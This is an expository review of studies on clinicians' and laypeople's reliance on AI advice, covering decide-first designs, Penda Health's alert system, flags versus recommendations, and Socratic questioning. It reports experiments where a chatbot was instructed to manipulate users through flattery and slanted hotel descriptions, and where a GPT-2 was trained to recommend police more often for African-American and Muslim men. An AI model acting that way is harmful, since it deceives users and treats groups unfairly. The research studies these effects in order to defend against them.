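Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear benefit from cognitive forcing in an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them. Without any protection, participants went along with 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings that appeared at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, participants went along with 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either of the other rates. The added effort may have made the warning less effective. However, these were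 laypeople resisting a sales pitch, and clinicians have more knowledge and more reason to check.

### Reading order in radiology

Experiments with laypeople had also given mixed results on whether it matters who answers first. In one, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's did slightly better, while another found no difference. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes both experiments and examines what experts do in their own field. Its participants were 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company, with a median of nine years' experience.

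Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each X-ray showed. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and marked those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles together with the image. The other eight completed their reading first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output, and could change their answers. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of at least ten radiologists who had read the image before the experiment.

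Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who decided first. The difference looks small because most findings were absent from most dogs, and everyone agreed about those. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the output from the start marked it present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first.

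The 60% cut-off allowed a sharper comparison, because a finding that scored 59% got no triangle and one that scored 61% did, although the AI's confidence was almost the same. Among radiologists who saw the output immediately, the share who marked a finding as present rose from 20% just below the cut-off to 48% just above it. Among those who decided first, it rose from 25% to 40%. They made nearly all their decisions before they saw any triangles, so most of that 15-point rise must reflect real differences between the findings. The extra 13 points in the other group are a reasonable estimate of how much the triangle influenced the readers. It mainly influenced decisions about minor findings. For findings that would need immediate medical care, the two groups marked almost the same share of the AI's flags as present (67% and 65%).

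Deciding first reduced agreement with good and bad advice alike. The researchers looked separately at findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, because the reference diagnosis is most trustworthy there:

- When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its output immediately gave the same wrong answer 38% of the time. Those who decided first did so 34% of the time.
- When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its output immediately contradicted it 4% of the time. Those who decided first did so 6% of the time.

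These gaps are small for groups of eleven and eight people, and the first could easily be due to chance. But radiologists who decided first hardly ever changed an answer, so most of their matches with the AI's errors (the 34%) were mistakes they had made independently. As in the simulated consultations where the researchers sometimes hid the AI's suggestion, much of what looks like overreliance was error that would have occurred without the AI.

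The most striking result was that the eight radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements. Even where the AI disagreed with them, they switched only about 5% of the time. The AI was more accurate than they were overall (94% against 90%), so they would have gained by switching more often. They found its advice useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the group that saw the AI's output from the start, and many of them spent very little time looking at it. The extra step did not make the work measurably slower. The median time per image was 139 seconds, compared with 152 for the other group, perhaps because that group was weighing the AI's output while reading the images.

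Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's output were also less likely to say they would seek a second opinion when they marked a finding the AI had not flagged. They said they would consult a colleague 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw the output from the start. For critical findings the figures were 9% and 22%, although some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Disagreement with the AI should be a useful warning to look again, and deciding first seems to have made the radiologists less responsive to it.

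In the experiment, the radiologists saw one image per dog, had no medical history, and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers, so they may have been less willing than usual to reopen a finished case.

### Physicians who diagnose before or after the AI

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had physicians and GPT-4 compare their reasoning. They wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner and recruited 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physician gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps.

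The researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five physicians to consult the AI either before or after answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered without the AI, though they could use ordinary references such as PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which gave its own assessment. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's assessment before answering. The system could also produce a table showing where the two sets of answers agreed, with a critique of each diagnosis from the physician and the AI. The AI-second group saw this table automatically, and the AI-first group could ask for it. Everyone could then question the AI before submitting a final answer.

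Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they assessed the case before seeing the AI's advice, and 85% when they saw the advice first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

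Seeing the AI's answer first may still be unsafe. The researchers planted no errors, and on these cases the AI outscored unaided physicians by 12 points. Any arrangement that moves physicians' answers closer to those of such an AI will tend to raise their scores, just as clinician A in the earlier example did better once the system improved. With a less accurate AI, the ranking could reverse.

The best evidence about harm comes from the AI-second group, because its members recorded answers before and after seeing the AI's advice. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8%. All but one of the 12 drops were a single point out of four. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look, because the 75% baseline came from the same physicians' first answers and no group reconsidered its answers without AI.

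Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians were willing to revise their answers. In the AI-second group, 14 of the 43 physicians never discussed the case with the system beyond the required entries, but all 14 changed something after reading its response. This may be partly because the physicians had to state whether they were keeping or revising their answers, whereas the radiologists could move on to the next case without reconsidering. The physicians also received arguments and criticisms, which may be harder to dismiss than a score.

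Deciding first had an unexpected drawback in this trial, because the physicians' answers influenced the AI. In the 58 cases the researchers examined, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the physician's answers along with the case, compared with 3% when it had received only the case. The AI was instructed to ignore the physician's input, but did not reliably do so. A physician who pastes in a wrong diagnosis may therefore get it back as apparent confirmation. A designer could avoid this by having the AI assess the case before it receives the physician's answer, and hiding the result until the physician has committed to that answer.

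In about 10% of AI-second cases, the system also failed to display the synthesis, which was meant to make physicians examine the disagreement. It made ordinary mistakes too. One physician noticed that it had reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold.

The trial used the same cases as the earlier one in which ordinary GPT-4 had barely helped physicians. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the structured collaboration, which is plausible because the AI scored about as well in both trials. But the physicians in the later trial were also more used to such tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The researchers describe their results as exploratory.

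### What a first answer protects

Recording a clinician's judgement before she sees the AI's advice preserves what she thought independently. If she and the AI reach the same diagnosis separately, their agreement is some evidence that it is correct, and much stronger evidence than if she had seen the AI's diagnosis first and accepted it. Hospitals can also use the record to count how often advice corrects mistakes and how often it creates them, as researchers did with the ear images.

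The veterinary experiment offers little sign that deciding first reduces missed findings. Radiologists who decided first missed 17% of the findings that were present, and those who saw the AI's output immediately missed 16%. In theory, deciding first should help, especially with cancers that the software misses, because clinicians who must finish their own reading before the AI's marks appear can't use those marks to skip areas.

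A clinician who decides first may become attached to a wrong answer. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that experts might resist changing their minds because reopening a completed analysis takes effort, people dislike abandoning work they have already done, and they look for evidence that supports what they already believe. They also cite research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even when the reversal had improved the outcome. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, similarly found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when these matched their own judgement. If clinicians mostly accept advice they already agree with, the AI will correct few of their errors.

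Clinicians who decide first don't always stick to their first answer. Those who diagnosed ear images switched in 79% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, compared with about 5% for the veterinary radiologists. The tasks were very different. The ear clinicians gave one diagnosis per image, and the AI was usually right when it disagreed with them. The radiologists had 33 boxes to reconsider for every dog, and many disagreements concerned minor findings on which experts differ. When a clinician has decided first and the AI disagrees, how she resolves the disagreement depends on how much work that takes and how much she trusts the AI.

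### AI that comments on what the clinician has written

An AI can review the clinician's own answer instead of offering a rival one. The clinician decides first, by writing her notes as usual, and the software interrupts only if it detects a problem. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, uses such a system, called AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked in 39,849 real patient visits. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship.

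Penda had started with advice on request. From February 2024, clinicians could press a button in the patient's electronic record to ask a language model for feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda reviewed 100 of the responses and judged 85 good or excellent and none unsafe. But reviewers found many cases in which clinicians had not acted on correct feedback that they had requested.

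In the version introduced in January 2025, the clinician doesn't have to ask for advice. When she fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that she must read and acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her plan unchanged. The red alert is thus a forcing function that applies only to the cases the model rates as most dangerous.

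Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left, when it was too late to act on the feedback, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. When the system went live, heavy use slowed it down, and engineers had to bring the average response time below three seconds. Designers had added the green tick because clinicians were otherwise waiting to see whether an alert would appear. A 30-second wait that is harmless in an online experiment could be an obstacle in clinics like these.

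To test the new version, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The software also ran for the other half, but those clinicians did not see its responses. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. During the main study period, from March to mid-April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided for every 14.

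Compulsory alerts alone did not produce this result. In the first month clinicians had to acknowledge every red alert, just as they did later, yet treatment errors fell by only 4% and diagnostic errors by 6%, and neither change was statistically reliable. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which Penda called the "left in red" rate, was at first 35–40% in both groups, even though only one group could see the alerts. Clinicians were closing the window and carrying on, as O'Sullivan and Schofield suspected of users of their SLOW checklist.

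Penda then appointed respected colleagues to coach the others, discussed cases where an alert had improved care and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Engineers also made the system faster and more reliable during the first month, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the coaching. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool but did not fall in the other group.

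This is much stronger evidence than a set of written cases, but it has weaknesses. The raters saw only the written record, so some of the apparent improvement, particularly the 32% fall in history-taking errors, may reflect fuller notes. Pairs of raters agreed only moderately on whether a visit contained an error. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

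The study also did not measure overreliance, because it did not separate right alerts from wrong ones. Raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last diagnosis check was red and 21% where it was green. The figures for treatment were 68% and 34%. The alerts therefore identified riskier visits, but raters found no serious diagnostic error in more than half of the visits left in red for diagnosis. Some clinicians were probably right to override the alert, but a "left in red" score would still have counted those overrides as failures.

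## Showing less of the answer or requiring a written reason

Clinicians who are made to wait for the AI's advice still receive a finished answer that they can accept in a second. Other designs leave some of the work to the clinician. The software can show only part of its reasoning, report a risk without naming an action, or present the evidence for several answers without recommending any. It can also require a written response before the clinician can continue.

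### Partial explanations

A partial explanation shows some of the steps behind an answer and leaves the user to work out the rest. Software that recommends a route, for example, might draw only part of it on the map. A user who wants to check the recommendation has to work out the missing part and may notice a better route while doing so. But users can also accept the recommendation without checking it.

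De Jong and colleagues (2025) compared partial, full and no explanations in two studies, one of 264 people looking for shortest paths and one of 210 people correcting text. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it further. On this evidence, designers whose software already shows full explanations have no reason to cut them down.

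That result is surprising if people overrely on AI because they do too little work, but it makes more sense if, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, people check advice when checking takes little effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes the explanations in their maze experiments. Written turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty. The simplest explanation showed the AI's path in red until it hit a barrier and in blue after that, so people could find the mistake at a glance. A complete route on a map similarly lets people spot an error, while a partial route may hide the stretch that contains it.

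Explanations of medical images are often harder to check. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment in which laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation written by a language model. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 14.6% with the prediction alone and by 21.1% with the explanation. The explanations often cited features that were ambiguous in the photograph, and people without training could not judge them.

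Physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Removing an explanation therefore seems most useful when the reader can't check it, and may do harm when the explanation would have exposed the error.

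### Flags instead of recommendations

Software can also describe a risk and leave the choice of action to the clinician. Hammaad Adam and colleagues tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022). Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it indicated he was Muslim.

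Some participants decided alone, and the rest had advice from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train one version to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Another version treated the groups equally. Some of those given advice saw it as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag for risk of violence when the model would have recommended police help, and no flag when it would have recommended medical help.

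Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men, although subtler cues, such as a name or accent, might have revealed bias. The table gives clinicians' results with AI as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

| Odds of calling the police | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Biased model** | | |
| African-American men, compared with white men | 1.54 | 1.12 |
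| Muslim men, compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Model suggested police or raised a flag, compared with when it did not | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| **Unbiased model** | | |
| Model suggested police or raised a flag, compared with when it did not | 2.74 | 1.57 |

Biased recommendations shifted clinicians' decisions, but biased flags had no detectable effect. Non-experts showed the same pattern, so clinical experience gave little protection. Ninety clinicians saw biased recommendations and 79 saw biased flags. With groups of this size, the fall from 1.54 to 1.12 could be due to chance if taken alone, but the fall from 2.82 to 0.87 is much too large for chance to explain.

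Rewording the advice did what Vejandla's three forcing functions failed to do for similar decisions. One plausible reason is that a flag leaves people to decide whether the risk justifies calling the police, while a forcing function makes them pause but still shows them the recommendation. Another possible explanation is that flags are easier to overlook, since they appeared on only some calls while recommendations appeared on every call.

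Reducing the influence of advice helps only when the advice is bad. Flags from the unbiased model also seem to have influenced clinicians less than its recommendations did. Clinicians followed those flags to some extent while ignoring the biased ones, which suggests they used some judgement. Adam and colleagues think the clinicians may have noticed that the biased model's advice pointed to calling the police unreasonably often. The experiment can't show how much good advice the flags caused people to miss, because the researchers compared how participants treated different groups of men and did not score each decision as right or wrong.

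### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller would remove the recommendation altogether. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023), he argues that existing forcing functions still focus on the machine's choice because, even if they withhold it at first, they explain only the option the machine recommends.

In Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, the person proposes the options and the software supplies evidence for and against each one. Miller contrasts an imagined adviser called Bluster, who recommends an option and justifies it, with one called Prudence, who helps people test the options they are already considering. A doctor who suspected pneumonia could ask which findings support it and which count against it, then do the same for heart failure. This resembles the deliberate reflection that Mamede and colleagues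 developed, except that software helps compile the lists of findings.

When the AI gives no recommendation for the doctor to accept, overreliance in the strict sense cannot occur. She can still go wrong if the evidence is inaccurate, if she never asks about the right disease, or if she reads only the evidence that suits her. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, observed and interviewed 12 clinicians as they worked through complex written cases. The clinicians gave a chatbot plenty of detail about the patient, then scanned its answer for a single cue that confirmed their view and moved on. They engaged more deeply when the AI's reasoning appeared in a visual layout that made comparison easy, or when they had to write the chatbot a formal clinical note as if to a specialist.

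*Criticality* describes a tool with this kind of layout, which finds evidence for each claim and labels it as supporting, neutral or contradictory. In a study with 13 participants, people gave better reasons for their decisions with this tool than with ChatGPT 5 Pro. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that they accepted wrong advice less often.

Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, tested a simpler design on 16 orthopaedic doctors, ten specialists and six residents. For each of 18 spinal X-rays, the doctor first recorded whether there was a fracture. The software then showed three similar X-rays from other patients with known diagnoses. Two matched the doctor's diagnosis and one had the opposite. The software gave no opinion on the original X-ray, and the doctor could then revise the answer.

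Accuracy was 78.8% before the doctors saw the similar cases and 80.9% afterwards. They changed 16 of their 288 answers, correcting 11 errors and abandoning five correct diagnoses. Even if every answer had come from a different doctor, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. Showing two agreeing cases for every opposing one may have encouraged doctors to keep their first answer. Residents found the similar cases more useful than specialists did, yet no resident became more accurate, so doctors' opinions of such a tool are a poor guide to whether it helps them.

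### Opposing arguments

The same research group at the University of Milano-Bicocca later developed the judicial protocol, in which the clinician acts as a judge who hears arguments for two diagnoses. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tried it with 16 spine surgeons and radiologists and 18 X-rays chosen for their difficulty. Each clinician first recorded a diagnosis. The software then displayed two heatmaps of the image, one supporting a fracture and the other no fracture, and the clinician could change the diagnosis.

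Experienced clinicians became more accurate on complex cases (P = .045), but less experienced ones did not reliably improve. The researchers suspect that two explanations were too much for the less experienced group to process. Clinicians may also need knowledge to tell a good argument from a merely plausible one, in which case the protocol would give the least help to those who need it most. The positive result is fragile because it comes from only some of the 16 participants and barely reaches significance. The study also had no comparison group that simply looked at the X-rays again, and none that received a single recommendation, so it cannot show whether opposing arguments reduce overreliance.

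The arguments can themselves mislead. Fregosi (2025), in *How to Explain in XAI?*, describes the protocol's justifications as persuasive by design and not necessarily factual. At least one of the two always supports a wrong answer. If the question is whether a bone is broken, the other supports the right answer. But a patient with an unexplained fever could have neither of the two diagnoses offered, which might leave the clinician in the same position as the Berlin students whose checklist omitted the correct disease.

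In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe an experiment that adds the missing comparison with a single recommendation. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five cases with one recommendation, then five with two competing diagnoses. For some participants, one system proposes both diagnoses, and for others, two systems each support a different one. The researchers were still collecting data in 2025.

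Fregosi predicts that clinicians will be more accurate with the single recommendation, because it leaves less ambiguity and takes less effort, but that competing diagnoses will give them a stronger sense that the decision is theirs. If so, the protocol would reduce accuracy somewhat but increase clinicians' sense of responsibility, which patients might not welcome. The experiment may not show whether the predictions are right, because everyone completes the single-recommendation cases first, and practice or fatigue could affect how they do later. The competing diagnoses also always include the correct one, whereas one in five single recommendations is wrong.

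### Requiring a written reply

People can click through a checklist without thinking, as participants in the SLOW trial may have done. Writing a sentence takes more effort, and putting reasons into words can reveal gaps in them. The manipulative-chatbot experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether a compulsory written reply would make a warning more effective. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to manipulate the participant in ten of its 28 turns. It might flatter someone before making a suggestion, or praise one hotel at length and describe the other in one flat sentence. The hotel it favoured cost more and had lower ratings, which participants could look up.

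A separate program monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, participants in two of the five groups saw an animated dog bark and a message with the suspected type of manipulation and a request to reconsider the exchange. One of these groups could dismiss the message, while the other had to type a reply of any length or content before continuing. Two more groups read a briefing about manipulation beforehand, and one of them also wrote an example of a manipulative message.

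| Group (30 people each) | Manipulative suggestions followed | Manipulative messages reported |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and written example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Dismissable warning | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning with compulsory reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning reliably reduced compliance, although the researchers had predicted that the warning that required a reply would protect people best. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissable warning.

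Groups of 30 can reveal large effects but not modest ones, because people varied a great deal. Within each group, the standard deviation of compliance was around 20 percentage points. For the difference between the two warnings,

standard error = √(20.9²/30 + 19.0²/30) ≈ 5.2 points.

The observed difference of 9.3 points therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 20. Requiring a written reply may have made no difference to the warning's effect, or it may have cancelled the whole benefit. Compared with no protection, the warning with a reply lowered compliance by 8.7 points, with an interval from about zero to 18. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 15 points and will often miss smaller ones. This experiment provides good evidence that the dismissable warning worked, but it does not establish that requiring a written reply made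 the warning less effective.

People in that group also had to write 12 or 13 compulsory replies in 28 turns. On average, the monitoring program flagged about nine of the ten planned manipulations and raised about four alarms at other turns, so several replies were about messages that the researchers had intended to be harmless. A single request for a reason, at one important decision, might work differently.

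### Whether a reason becomes a rationalisation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that having to reflect may have led people to rationalise. Someone who has to write about a suggestion they already like may come up with reasons to accept it and then find it harder to reject. This explanation rests mainly on the choices where the chatbot favoured one brand or business. In those choices, the group that had to reply complied more than any other and reported none of the manipulative messages. The researchers did not test that difference statistically.

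They also propose that composing a reply uses up attention people need to examine the chatbot's message. They did not measure attention or deliberation, so they cannot tell which explanation is right, or whether there is an effect to explain.

If writing a reason takes too much attention, software should require it rarely. If it encourages rationalisation, the wording of the request matters more. A doctor who is asked why she accepts the AI's diagnosis may just list points in its favour, but she has to look for a problem if she is asked which finding fits the diagnosis least. Mamede and Schmidt's review of reflection without AI supports the second kind of request, which sends her back to the evidence.

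Participants in the chatbot experiment replied to a warning about a recommendation but did not have to justify accepting it, and their choices had no real consequences. A clinician who enters a reason in a patient's record knows that colleagues or a court may read it later. That could make her check the advice more carefully or write whatever will be easiest to defend.

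## How Socratic questions about AI advice are built

A Socratic question asks for something more specific than a reason for accepting the AI's advice. In *The Thinker's Guide to the Art of Socratic Questioning*, Paul and Elder (2016) describe the method as systematic, disciplined questioning about what people believe and why. They wrote for schoolteachers, and researchers have since adapted their questions for clinical software.

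In Paul and Elder's 2006 edition, the leader of a Socratic discussion only asks questions and bases each one on the previous answer. If a student asks a question, the leader may reply only with another question.

Paul and Elder sort questions by the part of thinking they examine. In their account, all reasoning involves a purpose, a question to settle, information, inferences, concepts, assumptions, implications and a point of view. Suppose a doctor agrees with an AI that a feverish patient has pneumonia. A questioner could ask which findings the doctor is relying on (information), how she got from them to pneumonia (inferences) or what she is taking for granted about the X-ray (assumptions). He could also ask what will happen to the patient if the diagnosis is wrong (implications), or how a colleague who disagreed would read the same image (point of view).

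Other lists divide the questions differently. *Questions for a Socratic Dialogue*, a teaching handout, notes that Paul's original six types later became nine. The exact number matters little, because a questioner can often raise the same doubt under several types.

### Who uses the answer

Research on AI uses the word "question" for several different things. They are easiest to tell apart by who will use the answer.

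A reflective question, such as which finding fits the diagnosis least, is meant to help the clinician reconsider the diagnosis. The software may do nothing with her answer.

Information-seeking questions collect details the AI needs for its advice. In *BALAR* (2026), a language model acts as a physician interviewing a patient and writes multiple-choice questions that help it choose between competing diagnoses. BODHI, a framework described in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), makes a model more likely to ask the clinician for missing details. In written cases, it raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%. Such questions may well improve the advice, but they do not make the clinician examine it, since she could type in a missing laboratory result and accept whatever the AI then recommends.

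A teacher who gives a quiz already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the students do, while a Socratic tutor asks questions to improve students' reasoning. The AI assistant in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) pressed students for evidence about climate change and raised counterarguments they had missed, but would not make the decision for them. Many of its questions would also suit a clinician, but a clinician has to decide about a real patient, often when nobody yet knows the right answer.

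A question's wording can be misleading about its purpose. One system for back pain, described below, includes a question about when the patient had an earlier spinal operation. The system's prediction takes account of the operation but not of how long ago it was, so the clinician has to judge whether the operation still matters, even though the question sounds like a request for data.

Paul and Elder hope that students will eventually ask themselves such questions, but software might have the opposite effect on professionals. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) argues that someone who reflects only when a system prompts her may never develop the habit, and would lack it if the tool changed. This worry is reasonable but so far lacks empirical support.

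### What a question might add to a pause

A Socratic question gives the clinician time to think and directs her attention to a particular assumption, data point or alternative. A pause gives her only the time, so she has to work out how to use it.

In an invented case, a 68-year-old smoker arrives with sudden pain in his left side, and the AI suggests a kidney stone. His aorta, the body's main artery, is actually leaking into his abdomen, which can feel like a kidney stone but can kill him within hours. His blood pressure is low, which a stone would not normally explain. The doctor has seen several stones this week and is about to accept the suggestion.

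Suppose a clinician diagnoses a kidney stone in an older smoker with pain and low blood pressure. If the software asks whether she is confident in the diagnosis, she says yes and prescribes painkillers. If it instead asks how a kidney stone would explain the low blood pressure, she has no good answer, so she considers what else causes such pain in such a patient and orders an urgent scan.

The question about confidence is useless because she can answer it without looking at the case again. The question about blood pressure prompts her to re-examine a finding that the AI's suggestion doesn't explain, and leaves her to think of the aorta herself. If the software had asked whether she had considered a leaking aorta, it would in effect have made a second recommendation, which she might have accepted as quickly as the first.

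The case suits questioning because the doctor already knew that a leaking aorta can cause this pain, and the software picked the right finding to ask about. The software could do this without detecting that the suggestion was wrong, by always asking about the finding that fits the suggestion worst. But it would then also ask when the suggestion was right, and some of those questions would lead doctors to order unnecessary scans or abandon correct diagnoses.

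Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account of how questions might work in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*. A question prompts the clinician to reflect and leaves her to judge for herself. That makes her more confident in her ability to decide, which motivates her to engage more closely with the case. She should then be less likely to accept wrong advice.

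The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, many of them in education. Fischer and colleagues did not test whether their questions improve decisions, leaving that to later work. The best medical support comes from the experiments on structured reflection without AI. It is still a hypothesis that software can choose the right thing to ask about, and that its questions will make clinicians reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice. The step about confidence could do harm, because a clinician who trusts her own judgement more may dismiss correct AI advice.

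*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) is also a proposal. It combines cognitive forcing with Socratic questioning for scientists, who would stop and question an AI-assisted contribution before it informs an important research decision.

### Ten things to ask about

Fischer and colleagues adapted Paul and Elder's questions to AI advice by combining them with an existing bank of more than 50 questions that users commonly have about AI systems, such as why a system made a prediction or what would have changed it. Designers normally use the bank to choose explanations that answer users' questions. Fischer and colleagues reversed this by using the explanation to form a question for the user. If an explanation shows that age contributed most to a prediction, the software can present the question of whether age is relevant for this patient.

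The resulting taxonomy has ten elements that a question can address, arranged here in five groups with examples adapted from the paper.

| Subject | Elements | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Case information; relevance of data; dataset | Does this symptom point to the suspected disease, or could it have another cause? |
| The system's reasoning | Causal structure of the recommendation; model behaviour | Would you choose this treatment for someone five years older? |
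| Other options | Alternatives to the recommendation; changes that would make an outcome more likely | Could the patient stop smoking before surgery to improve the odds? |
| The clinician | Assumptions and expectations | How does the recommendation compare with what you expected? |
| The patient and the outcome | Stakeholder preferences; consequences | Would the patient rather avoid a long stay in hospital? |

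Questions about case information check whether the patient's record is accurate and complete. Questions about relevance check whether a recorded fact supports the recommendation for this patient. Questions about the dataset concern the patients whose data the system was trained on. For example, cardiovascular disease has different symptoms in men and women, and systems trained mostly on men often misdiagnose women. Software could show a question about the dataset whenever a patient differs greatly from the people in it.

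Questions about model behaviour concern the rules and thresholds built into the system. If its recommendation changes at age 50, a clinician may want to reconsider it for a patient who is 48.

Fischer and colleagues also recommend questions that require people to analyse, evaluate or create something. For example, a question might ask whether the patient's age should affect the decision, rather than ask the clinician to recall it. An orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher reviewed the categories and found none missing, but warned that questions should help and not irritate. The surgeon suggested adding a brief note on why each question is worth considering.

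The sample questions vary in quality. One is whether the clinician has considered that the model is wrong in one case out of ten. This may remind her to be careful, but it gives her no way to tell whether the model is wrong about the current patient. It also fits poorly with the researchers' view that developers and regulators, not clinicians, should assess how well a system performs.

### From patient data to a question

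The back-pain system developed from a proposal by Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues in *Reflection Machines* (2023). A reflection machine is a second program that works alongside a decision-support system and questions the decision the clinician is about to make.

Haselager and colleagues illustrate the need for Socratic questions with a 40-year-old man who has had back pain for over a year. A Dutch prediction tool, based on patient questionnaires and past outcomes, put his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%. The surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological therapy, but the pain persisted. Eventually a physiotherapist suspected spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the canal around the spinal nerves. A scan confirmed it, and surgery relieved his symptoms. He had shown signs of stenosis from the start. Walking brought on leg pain that went away with rest, and he tended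 to lean forward.

The proposed machine would base its questions on three things:

- the weakest evidence for the option the clinician has chosen
- the strongest evidence for the alternative
- missing evidence, such as a test nobody has done, that could change the decision

For this patient, the most useful question would have been about the leg pain. A reflection machine could have generated it only if someone had recorded the pain in a form the machine could use. One of the experts who reviewed the taxonomy also pointed out that it is hard to generate questions about facts missing from the data.

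Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, describe a working prototype. It reproduces a back-pain tool that clinicians have used for several years and adds questions. One of them takes four steps to produce:

1. The system receives the patient's data, including age, previous operations and whether the patient expects to recover.
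2. It predicts how likely each of three treatments is to succeed and displays the results as bar charts.
3. The clinician picks a treatment and chooses whether to look for changes that would raise or lower its predicted success. The program calculates predictions for all possible combinations of inputs. It then selects the one that gives the greatest change in the prediction for the smallest change in the patient's data.
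4. The program presents this change as a question.

In the published example, the patient does not expect to recover, and the system predicts a 23.40% chance that surgery will succeed. Changing that one input from "no" to "yes" raises the prediction to 46.32%. The software therefore displays a question about whether the patient's expectation can be changed.

The clinician could respond by discussing the patient's fears or trying therapy before deciding on an operation. She might also notice that the prediction depends heavily on one questionnaire answer, and check that the patient understood the question.

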